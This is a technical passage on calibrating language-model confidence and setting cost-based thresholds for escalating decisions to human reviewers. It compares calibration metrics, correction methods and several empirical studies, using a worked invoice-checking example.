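A language model that decides for itself when to escalate may have no written threshold to compare with h − 1/R. The preprint by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, introduced in the first section, is the most direct attempt so far to measure the thresholds these models use.

The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, mostly with 250 cases per condition. Each model read a case with the note on the decision tree's accuracy and made a prediction. In a second turn, it chose whether to implement or escalate that prediction. The standard prompt did not mention costs, so the results show each model's default behaviour.

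The implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which a straight line fitted to a model's escalation rates crosses 50%:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

The higher a model's threshold, the more readily it escalates instead of acting. The paper's introduction reverses this at one point, but its results use the terms consistently. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

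For the invoice company, whose threshold is 0.833, the two models with the closest thresholds are Qwen3.5-397B and Mistral Small 24B. That would not be enough reason to choose either, because a single number doesn't show how consistently a model escalates. A model that followed a threshold exactly would escalate every case below it and none above it. In the study, escalation rates changed gradually with accuracy, and for several models they sometimes rose as accuracy increased.

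#### What the models seemed to believe about themselves

The researchers also ran the test without the note. They then looked up which stated accuracy had led the same model to escalate equally often, and took that as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loan applications both without the note and with a note stating 85% accuracy, its self-estimate for loans would be 85%. This method assumes that the note affects escalation only by changing the model's estimate of its accuracy.

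Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low for some types of loan application and up to 27 points too high for some types of Wikipedia comment. These errors cancelled in the average, as they do in the signed gap. A company that used the model for both tasks would see too many loan applications escalated and too few comments.

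#### Changing the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to a chosen threshold. They set R at 4, which gives a threshold of 75%. Judged by expected cost, the right choice was to escalate if accuracy for that type of case was below 75% and to act if it was above. Their interventions were a sentence stating that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, more reasoning before the answer, and both together.

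| Share of right choices | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With cost sentence | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The cost sentence alone hardly changed Qwen3.5-9B's choices. More reasoning alone made the model's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its share of right choices stayed the same. The two interventions worked much better together, presumably because the model needed reasoning to use the cost information. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 cases each, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

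Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the note, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio R and compared the result with 1. For a stated accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 6, the result is 0.20 × 6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the model should escalate. The training used three of the datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The researchers tested the model on all four datasets with three ways of describing the costs. The model made the right choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. The results were equally good on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

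These scores assume that the person who reviews an escalated case is never wrong, because the study treats that person's own preference as the correct answer. The scores also depend on the note, which gives the accuracy that a company would normally have to estimate.

When the researchers removed the note, the share of right choices fell from 100% to about 84% on the two datasets they report. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use an accuracy figure but not to estimate its own. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually a figure between 75% and 85% that tended to be too high. At very high or very low cost ratios this rarely mattered, because any figure in that range led to the same choice. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

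## What a low calibration error does not show

An ECE close to zero does not show that a company's checker sends the right invoices to the clerk. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over groups of invoices, but an escalation rule has to distinguish between individual invoices.

### The same confidence for every invoice

The checker that gives every invoice a confidence of 0.78 and is right on 78% of them has an ECE of zero. At a cost ratio of 6, it escalates all 1,000 invoices because 0.78 is below the threshold. That costs 1,000, compared with 880 for the original checker, whose ECE is 0.05. At a cost ratio of 3, the threshold is 0.667, so the constant checker acts on every invoice and makes 220 mistakes, which cost 660. The original checker acts on the 800 invoices with a confidence of 0.75 or above, makes 140 mistakes and escalates the other 200, for a total cost of 620.

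Lin and colleagues point out that any system can get a perfect ECE by stating its overall success rate as its confidence every time, which does not show which decisions are more likely to be correct.

The next table adds a third checker, made by replacing each of the original checker's confidence levels with the measured accuracy at that level. Its costs are the lowest possible with the original checker's scores, assuming the clerk is always right.

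| Cost ratio | Threshold | Original (ECE 0.05) | Constant (ECE 0) | Corrected (ECE 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 620 | 660 | 620 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 880 | 1,000 | 840 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 920 | 1,000 | 920 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The constant and corrected checkers both have an ECE of zero, but at a cost ratio of 6 the constant checker costs 160 more because it does not tell invoices apart, which ECE does not measure. At the same ratio, miscalibration makes the original checker cost 40 more than the corrected one. At a ratio of 15, miscalibration adds more cost than failing to tell invoices apart. The original checker acts on the 400 invoices it scores at 0.95, although it is right on only 90% of them, and ends up costing more than the constant one.

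### The Brier score and expected cost

The Brier score responds to both faults. With pᵢ for the confidence in case i, and yᵢ equal to 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. The original checker scores 0.1605 and the constant one 0.1716, which matches their order by cost at ratios of 3 and 6. A standard decomposition from 1973 shows where the difference comes from:

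Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate.

| | Original | Constant |
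|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0136 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |
| Brier score | 0.1605 | 0.1716 |

The constant checker is better on reliability, but the original gains more from resolution than it loses on reliability. The uncertainty term is the same for both because they make the same decisions. This term differs between systems with different accuracy, so a more accurate system can have the better Brier score even if its confidence is useless. That is reasonable when a company is choosing a whole system, but the reliability and resolution terms are better for judging the confidence alone.

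Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, connect scores of this kind to the cost of escalation. They start with a known cost ratio. If one wrong action costs 1, an escalation costs γ = 1/R, and the average cost per case is

coverage × accepted-set error + γ × (1 − coverage).

For the original checker at a ratio of 6, the cost is 0.6 × 0.133 + 0.4/6, or about 0.147 wrong actions per invoice. If the ratio is unknown, the cost is averaged over a range of values of γ, and a parameter n sets how much weight each value gets. Every version is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a system gets its best expected score by stating its true probabilities.

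For a choice between two answers, such as approving or refusing payment, the version with n = 1 is exactly four times the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore the average cost per invoice, in wrong actions, if γ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which covers all cost ratios from 2 upwards. This average can mislead about a particular ratio, since the constant checker has the worse Brier score but is cheaper at a ratio of 15. A company should compute the expected cost at its own cost ratio if that ratio is known and unlikely to change, and use a scoring rule otherwise.

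*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states the general result that bounded proper scoring rules correspond one to one with decision problems that have bounded payoffs. Choosing a scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing which decisions matter. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. This version gives more weight to high cost ratios, and its penalty for a mistake grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

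They also object to the area under the risk-coverage curve, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores and would not change if the invoice checker halved all of them. Their own measures assign the same penalty to every escalation, so they don't account for a reviewer who does worse on some cases than on others.

### Errors that cross the threshold

The original checker's confidence is wrong by 0.05 at every level, yet this miscalibration adds 40 to the cost at a ratio of 6 and nothing at a ratio of 3. An error in confidence changes a choice only if the threshold lies between the stated confidence and the true accuracy. At a ratio of 6, this happens for the 200 invoices at 0.85. At a ratio of 3, correcting the confidence would not change any choice, because confidence and accuracy are both below the threshold at the 0.65 level, where accuracy is 60%, and both above it at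 the next level, 0.75, where accuracy is 70%.

Gopalan and Hu describe two measures based on this idea. The first is the loss to someone who faces one particular decision and takes the confidence at face value. For the invoice company at a ratio of 6, this loss is the 40 units just mentioned. The second, *calibration decision loss*, is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) introduced it for forecasts that many people use for different purposes. If the company considers only the choice between acting and escalating, the largest loss from its checker's miscalibration is 400 units, at a ratio of 20. That equals 20 wrong actions, or 0.02 per invoice.

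For choices between acting and escalating, this loss cannot exceed the exact ECE. When a choice is wrong, the threshold lies between the true accuracy and the confidence. The average loss per invoice, measured in wrong actions, is the distance from the true accuracy to the threshold, so it is at most the calibration gap. A low ECE therefore guarantees a small loss on these choices, provided the estimate is sound. As *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states, people can act on calibrated predictions as though they were the best possible ones.

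The guarantee only compares different ways of using the same number. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone could do better by responding differently to some of the values. The constant checker meets this condition. For example, someone with a cost ratio of 6 who sees only 0.78 on every invoice can do no better than escalate them all.

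*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines *decision calibration*, a related requirement for systems that choose among many labels. The system's predictions must give the right expected loss to anyone choosing among a limited number of actions. The amount of data needed to train such a system then depends on the number of actions, which is only two when the choice is between acting and escalating, and not on the number of different predictions the system can make.

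The original checker fails this test even at a ratio of 3, where all its choices are right. Its confidences imply 100 mistakes among the 800 invoices it acts on, so a company that trusted them would budget for a total cost of 500. The checker actually makes 140 mistakes, and the total cost is 620. The constant checker passes because it predicts its costs correctly at every ratio. Decision-based measures of calibration account for where errors occur, but they still need to be paired with a measure of discrimination.

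### Groups hidden in an average

Suppose a checker gives 200 invoices a confidence of 0.85 and is right on 170 of them, which is perfect calibration. It is right on 95 of the 100 invoices from regular suppliers, but on only 75 of the 100 from new suppliers. With a cost ratio of 6, meaning that a mistake costs six times as much as an escalation, it acts on all 200. Its 25 mistakes on the new suppliers' invoices cost as much as 150 escalations, while escalating all of those invoices would have taken only 100. In the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the errors in GPT-5-mini's self-estimates cancelled across types of case in much the same way.

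Shaikh gives an inequality that covers both this example and the constant checker. Write B for the probability that a decision is correct given all the information available about the case, and B̂ for the confidence the system states. Then

ECE = E| E[B − B̂ | B̂] | ≤ E|B − B̂|.

The right-hand side is the average absolute error in the probability for individual cases. ECE averages the signed errors of all cases with the same confidence before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative errors can cancel. A high ECE therefore means that the average absolute error for individual cases is large, but that error can also be large when ECE is low.

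In the supplier example, if each supplier group's accuracy is the true probability for each of its invoices, every confidence is off by 0.10 even though the ECE is zero. If the original checker's accuracy at each of its five levels is the true probability for each invoice at that level, the constant checker's confidence is off by an average of 0.104 per invoice, and its ECE is also zero.

The case-level error is also what limits the cost of bad escalations. Shaikh proves that, with the threshold set by the costs, the extra cost per case is at most R × E|B − B̂|. For the constant checker at a ratio of 6, the bound is 624 for 1,000 invoices. It really loses 160 compared with the corrected checker, so the bound holds but is loose. (An earlier draft claimed the result for any threshold. Shaikh withdrew that claim and published a counterexample.)

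Nobody can observe B, but there is a second bound, R × √(Brier score of B̂ − Brier score of B). The Brier score of B is the same for all systems that use the same information to estimate the same decisions' chances of success, so the system with the lowest Brier score has the best guarantee. The preprint's claim that calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule refers to this case-level error. It treats ECE as a warning sign and the Brier score as the measure to improve.

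A tester can look for hidden groups by computing the signed gap separately for new suppliers, large payments, foreign currencies and so on, but this finds only the groups that someone thinks to check.

### Rare confident mistakes

A system cannot distinguish some wrong decisions from right ones. Shaikh simulated a small model that hands difficult cases to a larger one, and made some of its failures produce the same signals as successes. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37% of cases, because these failures looked safe. The share of such failures was set in the simulation, so the results do not show how common they are in real models.

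ECE can even improve when a system becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Sakai's *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* gives an example with nine questions in three bins. Raising the confidence in one wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the ECE from 0.178 to 0.156, because the bin was underconfident as a whole and the change brings its average confidence closer to its accuracy. The squared error for that answer rises from 0.16 to 0.36, so a Brier score based on the stated confidence correctly gets worse.

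Sakai proposes a measure that penalises every change of this kind. It is the harmonic mean of the average confidence in correct answers and one minus the average confidence in wrong ones. But this measure also rewards false certainty. The invoice checker scores 0.39. If its confidence were set to 1 at its two highest levels and 0 at the other three, its score would rise to 0.65, even though 80 of the 600 decisions with a confidence of 1 would be wrong.

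Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 in the same way at every level. At a confidence of 0.95, such a gap means twice as many mistakes as expected. At 0.55 it means about a ninth more. Their *calibrated size ratio* divides each mistake by the error probability the system stated:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1 − pᵢ), summed over the wrong decisions.

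A mistake at 0.95 confidence counts as 20 and a mistake at 0.55 as about 2.2. The expected ratio for a calibrated system is 1. The invoice checker's ratio is 1.51, so its mistakes are what a calibrated system would produce on about 1,510 invoices. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.10, so this is strong evidence of overconfidence.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any dataset with at least one mistake, some assignment of confidences gives an ECE below 1/N and an arbitrarily high size ratio. If the invoice checker made one of its existing mistakes with a confidence of 0.9999, the ratio would rise by about 10 and the ECE would change by less than 0.002. In tests on 15 public datasets, the ratio was more than one standard deviation above 1 for six sets of uncorrected scores. That number rose to 11 after isotonic regression, a common correction described in the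 next section, because the method can assign a confidence of exactly 1 to decisions that turn out wrong.

The size ratio helps detect overconfidence at confidences near 1, but it is a poor general replacement for ECE. The constant checker has a ratio of exactly 1, and many systems whose errors cancel would too, because the ratio adds all cases together without binning them. The checker with the reversed accuracies at 0.75 and 0.85 has a ratio of 1.07, well within chance variation, although it escalates the wrong 200 invoices. The formula also fails when a system makes a mistake at a confidence of 1, which language models often output. Martin-Maroto and colleagues suggest capping confidence slightly below 1, but say that the effects need more study.

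They pair the ratio with *confidence-weighted accuracy*, the share of total stated confidence that belongs to correct decisions. It is 0.799 for the original checker and 0.780 for the constant one, so it does reflect the difference in discrimination.

### A test on healthcare workflows

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tests calibration and escalation on the same decisions. Its 400 synthetic episodes are built from 40 hand-written situations, such as a refill request or a call about chest pain. Each situation has a clean version and four altered ones, in which a key fact is missing, an outdated summary appears, two sources conflict or a warning sign arrives late. The model can answer, request clarification, decline or escalate to a person, and it outputs its confidence in that choice.

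The researchers kept 80 episodes for tuning and tested five open models on the other 320, of which 100 required escalation. A correct decision about whether to escalate earned 1 point, an unnecessary escalation lost 1 and a missed one lost 5. For the results below, the researchers prompted the models with a list of risks to check and told them that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones.

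| Model | ECE | AUROC | Missed escalations | Points per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.10 | 0.67 | 32% | +0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.16 | 0.71 | 48% | +0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 46% | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 90% | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.54 | 0.48 | 97% | −0.82 |

The best-calibrated model missed the fewest escalations and the worst-calibrated missed the most, so ECE has some relevance here. But Gemma-3-4B missed slightly more escalations than Qwen3-4B, even though its ECE is about half as large. Qwen3.5-9B missed almost a third of the escalations despite an ECE of 0.10. Escalating every episode would score −0.375, which is better than the two lowest-scoring models.

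Compared with a neutral prompt, the risk checklist lowered Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.14 to 0.10 and its missed escalations from 48% to 32%. But its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so its confidence became better calibrated but worse at separating right choices from wrong ones. The overall ECE also does not show the large differences between versions of an episode. The model's choice was acceptable in 97% of clean episodes, 78% of those with conflicting sources and 69% of those with a missing fact.

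Zheng and colleagues then tried to use the stated confidence to trigger escalation. They tuned a rule for each of the five models on the 80 reserved episodes, but the best rule always left the model's choices unchanged. Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong choices. In one episode, a new potassium result was dangerously high and contradicted an earlier one. Gemma-3-4B described the danger correctly but, with a confidence of 0.95, declined the request instead of escalating it.

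Simple text rules did better. The researchers wrote detectors for contradictions, missing information and alarming symptoms, and combined them with the stated confidence. This cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. The detectors alone scored as well as the combination for four models and better for Qwen3.5-9B. However, the detectors depended on particular words. They matched all 30 of the phrases chosen to trigger them and none of the 30 paraphrases, so "shortness of breath" counted as a warning sign but "dyspnea" did not. One rule also wrongly detected a numb arm in "pharmacy, lot number" because those words contain the letters "arm" and "numb".

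The benchmark is weak evidence about medicine. Its reference answers follow one author's policy, and its 320 test episodes come from only 32 independent situations. The largest model has 9.7 billion parameters, so the miss rates may not apply to leading systems. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's misses were relatively mild. When it should have escalated, it asked for clarification 29% of the time and answered directly only 3% of the time. On episodes with a single acceptable action, the detectors gave it no advantage. The benchmark does show that one system can have a fairly low ECE, confidence that is useless for deciding when to escalate, and many missed escalations.

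### The person who reads the confidence

Calibration guarantees even less when a person reads the confidence and makes the decision than when a program compares the confidence with a threshold, because the person also has an opinion about the case.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person never becomes less inclined to say yes when their own confidence or the system's goes up. They prove that in some situations no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated system.

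An invoice version shows how this can happen. The confidence is the checker's probability that an invoice is payable, and the clerk forms an impression of the invoice before seeing that probability. Each cell of the table covers 100 invoices and gives the share that are actually payable.

| | Checker says 0.40 | Checker says 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk doubtful | 10% | 80% |
| Clerk inclined to pay | 70% | 40% |

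The checker is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the invoices in the first column and 60% of those in the second are payable. The clerk's impression is also informative, since 45% of the invoices in the first row and 55% of those in the second are payable. The best policy gets 300 of the 400 invoices right, but it requires the clerk to refuse payment when the clerk's impression and the checker's confidence both favour paying. A clerk who treats higher confidence as a reason to pay can get at most 280 right.

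The system's confidence is *aligned* with the person's if this kind of reversal doesn't occur. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a rational person can then reach the best decisions. One way to ensure alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the system separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the invoice example, the checker would show 0.10 or 0.80 to a doubtful clerk and 0.70 or 0.40 to one inclined to pay. A clerk who paid whenever the number was above 0.5 would get all 300 right. But the company would have to record the clerk's impression before showing the confidence.

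*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards people saw.

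When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. A fourth group had the same biased cards as the worst-aligned group, but the AI's confidence had been multicalibrated, which is the proposed remedy. This improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for people whose first guess was already right. The experiment supports the theory in a simple game where the researchers controlled what people knew.

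People may also learn poorly from a well-calibrated display. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type linked to cancer. They practised with an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the predicted type.

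Only the first group became better calibrated. The reliability term of their Brier scores fell by about 0.020 to 0.041, while that of the other two groups hardly changed. The novices had started out far too certain, and the cautious display made them less so. Their accuracy improved no more than that of the other groups, so they didn't learn from it which cells were difficult. The test took place in the same session, so the effect may not last.

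These results concern what people learned. A display that helps people decide with the AI present may need the opposite adjustment. Both lines of research cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI's advice sounded more certain than its calibrated probabilities. An invoice company might therefore use one number for its threshold and show the clerk another. According to the 2026 study, the calibrated probability should then remain available, and the company should be open about any change to the displayed number. The company would also need to test the threshold number against audited answers and the displayed number by its effect on the clerk's decisions.

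## Correcting confidence and setting the threshold

At a cost ratio of 6, the invoice checker's overconfidence costs the company 40 units. The company can recover them by correcting the confidence or by moving the threshold. Either change relies on audited invoices and will tend to look better on those invoices than on later ones. The company therefore has to hold back some audited invoices for a final test.

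### The order of work

1. Collect cases with known answers that the system did not see in training, and divide them into three sets. Keep all decisions from one case in the same set.
2. Fit the correction on the first set.
3. Apply it to the second set and choose the threshold there.
4. Freeze both.
5. Run the system once on the third set and report the result.

The company might use 400 of its 1,000 invoices for the correction, 300 for the threshold and 300 for the test. With a threshold of 0.80, the checker would act on about 180 of the test invoices and get about 24 wrong. The accepted-set error would again be 13.3%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 19%. If the company then adjusts the threshold because it dislikes the result, it has used the test invoices for fitting and needs new ones for the next test.

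### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* first divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature. With logits z₁ to z_K for K possible answers, the corrected confidence is

q = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The answer with the highest logit stays the same, so the system's decisions and accuracy don't change.

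With only two answers, the formula raises the odds to the power 1/T:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/T).

A tester can therefore apply temperature scaling to a confidence that a language model outputs as a number, without access to the logits. But a confidence of exactly 1 stays at 1 whatever the temperature, because its odds are infinite.

The usual way to choose T is to minimise the *log loss* on the correction set. Log loss is the average of −ln(r), where r is the probability the system gave to the right answer. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in a fraction of a second because they had to search for only one number.

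For the invoice checker, the best temperature is about 1.31. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. Raised to the power 1/1.31, these become about 9.5 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.90. The other levels change as follows, next to the results of isotonic regression:

| Original confidence | Share correct | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
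| 0.65 | 60% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 0.05 to about 0.012 on these invoices. It makes calibration slightly worse at the lowest confidence level, because it moves every confidence towards 0.5 and the checker was already underconfident there.

### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* replaces each confidence p with f(p), where f is the function that minimises

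Σᵢ (f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², provided that f never falls as p rises.

As before, yᵢ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. To find f, a program starts with the share of correct decisions at each confidence level. Wherever that share falls from one level to the next higher one, the program merges the two levels and assigns their combined share to both. It repeats this until no share falls. The invoice checker's shares never fall, so each confidence becomes the measured accuracy at its level, which gives the corrected checker from the previous section.

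Isotonic regression's ECE of zero on the invoices used for fitting is not evidence that it will be well calibrated on new ones, because the method sets each confidence equal to the accuracy it found in the fitting data. The method can also fit chance results when confidences are continuous. If the system happens to be right on the invoice with the highest confidence, isotonic regression assigns a corrected confidence of exactly 1 to that invoice and to any later invoice whose original confidence is at least as high. If the true accuracy at the top of the range is 90%, this happens nine times out of ten.

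Guo and colleagues found that simple corrections usually did better than flexible ones. In one test, they used 5,000 images to fit corrections for a 110-layer image classifier with 100 possible labels. On new images, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A third method, which fitted a full matrix of weights to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it had about 10,000 numbers to fit.

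### Poor ranking

Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can rank cases in a better order. The checker with reversed accuracies is right on 87.5% of the invoices it gives a confidence of 0.75 and 72.5% of those it gives 0.85. Temperature scaling still gives the second group higher confidence than the first. Isotonic regression gives both groups a confidence of 0.80, so at a cost ratio of 6 the checker escalates both. This lowers its total cost from 850 to 720, but acting on the first group and escalating the second would lower it to 670.

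A correction that can reverse the order could reach 670. *Histogram binning*, for example, replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin, regardless of the accuracy in neighbouring bins. But a correction based only on confidence cannot separate two invoices that have the same confidence, so it would not help the checker that gives every invoice 0.78.

When there are more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can change how some cases rank by confidence, though usually not by much. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) observe that a single temperature typically lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers. They instead predict a separate temperature for each input, using information beyond the confidence itself.

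### When a correction is necessary

The invoice company doesn't need to correct the checker's confidence if its cost ratio stays fixed. At a ratio of 6, raising the threshold from 0.833 to 0.9 makes the checker escalate the 200 invoices at 0.85, which reduces the total cost from 880 to 840. Temperature scaling with the threshold left at 0.833 gives the same result, because it lowers the confidence on those invoices from 0.85 to 0.79.

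Suppose instead that mistakes on half the invoices cost 15 times as much as an escalation, perhaps because the amounts are larger, and that both halves have the same mix of confidences. The right threshold on true probabilities is then 0.833 for one half and 0.933 for the other. The company's options cost:

| Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Original confidence, threshold from each invoice's cost ratio | 1,040 |
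| Original confidence, threshold of 0.9 for all | 1,020 |
| Escalate everything | 1,000 |
| Corrected confidence, threshold from each invoice's cost ratio | 920 |

The company could also keep the original confidence, tune a separate threshold for each half, and get the same 920. This becomes impractical when the cost of a mistake depends on the exact invoice amount, because every invoice then has its own threshold. To set them all, the company would have to know the true accuracy at every confidence level, which a correction estimates.

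### The Laya study

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, a September 2026 preprint by Gowthamkumar Nandakishore, tested these steps on a small open model that answers fixed questions about business cases. The cases cover customer service, invoice processing, security incidents and records of AI agents' work. The test set has 400 cases with five questions each, for a total of 2,000 decisions.

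The model was right 76.7% of the time, with a mean confidence of 55.3%. It was underconfident in every bin, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equalled the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, 0.214. The main cause was a setting in the published model that divided the logits by temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98. The temperature that best fit the data was below 1.

#### Choosing a correction

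The publisher had trained the model on all the available training cases, so Nandakishore split the 400 test cases in half, fitted the corrections on one half and measured the results on the other. He had set the plan in advance, including a rule to select the correction with the lowest log loss on the fitting cases.

| Correction | Log loss, fitting cases | Log loss, new cases | ECE, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
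| None | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.204 |
| One temperature (0.469) | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.037 |
| One temperature per question type | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.040 |
| Vector scaling | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.031 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.446 | 0.774 | 0.051 |

Vector scaling gives each possible answer its own multiplier and was used only on multiple-choice questions. A sixth method was identical to fitting one temperature per question type.

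Isotonic regression performed best on the fitting cases but had the highest log loss on the new ones, though the difference from no correction could have been due to chance. It still reduced the ECE from 0.204 to 0.051. The two measures can disagree because log loss heavily penalises giving the right answer a probability near zero. The study counted any probability below 10⁻¹² as 10⁻¹², which gives a loss of 27.6. Ten such answers among 1,000 decisions would add almost 0.28 to the average log loss but could barely change the ECE.

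Nandakishore also trained his own version of the model, with a separate set of 240 cases for fitting the corrections. The rule again chose isotonic regression, which this time lowered the log loss on new cases, but not significantly. A company choosing between corrections should compare them on cases it did not use to fit them.

The second model's results also show why the correction set must exclude training cases. Temperatures fitted on separate cases gave an ECE of 0.024 on new ones. Temperatures fitted on the model's training cases gave 0.087, because its confidence looked more reliable on familiar cases than it was on new ones.

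#### The threshold on new cases

The plan was then to use the lowest threshold that kept the error rate among accepted decisions at or below 10% on the fitting cases. This was 0.70, where the model acted on 64.4% of decisions and was wrong on 9.2% of those. On the new cases, it acted on 67.2% and was wrong on 14.0% of those (95% interval 11.4% to 16.9%). The confidence was still useful, since random escalation at the same rate would have let through 6.5 percentage points more errors.

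The new cases were no harder than the fitting cases. When Nandakishore ranked decisions by the uncorrected confidence and accepted the top 64.4%, the error was 14.3% on the fitting cases and 12.7% on the new ones. With the isotonic confidence, the error was 9.2% on the fitting cases and 13.0% on the new ones. The correction had been fitted to the model's mistakes on the fitting cases and gave those cases low confidence. Choosing the threshold on the same cases therefore made the corrected confidence seem better at separating right decisions from wrong ones than it was.

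He tested two remedies after seeing the results, so the findings for these are less reliable than those from the planned tests. The first used a single temperature. The same rule then gave a threshold of 0.75, with an error of 9.4% on the fitting cases and 10.0% on the new ones. The second kept isotonic regression but required the upper end of a confidence interval to be below 10%. This gave a threshold of 0.80 and an error of 10.1% on the new cases, although the model acted on only 53.4% of them. He also recommends fitting the correction on one half of the fitting cases and choosing the threshold on the other, as in the order of work above.

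The correction changed how many decisions passed a given threshold, but hardly changed their ranking by confidence. At a threshold of 0.70, the uncorrected model acted on only 18.8% of decisions. A single temperature raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.780. When the model acted on a case only if all five of its answers passed a threshold of 0.80, 11 of the 200 new cases qualified, and their error rate was not significantly lower than that of randomly chosen cases.

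These results come from one author and one small model. The "right" answers are the averaged outputs of another language model on synthetic cases, so accuracy means agreement with that model. The dataset's publisher gives an example in which that model missed a duplicate invoice. The fitting procedure's failures are more general than the exact error rates, but they might be smaller if it were fitted on more than a few hundred cases.

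### Guarantees on the error rate

The upper-limit remedy is a simple member of a family of methods designed to keep errors below a target. These methods don't assume a particular relationship between confidence and accuracy, but most assume that the cases used to choose the threshold are *exchangeable* with future ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. A common, stronger assumption is that all cases are independent draws from the same source.

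#### Errors among all cases

*Conformal risk control* limits the average of a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. A suitable loss is 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. With n cases, the method chooses the lowest threshold for which

(wrong decisions acted on + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

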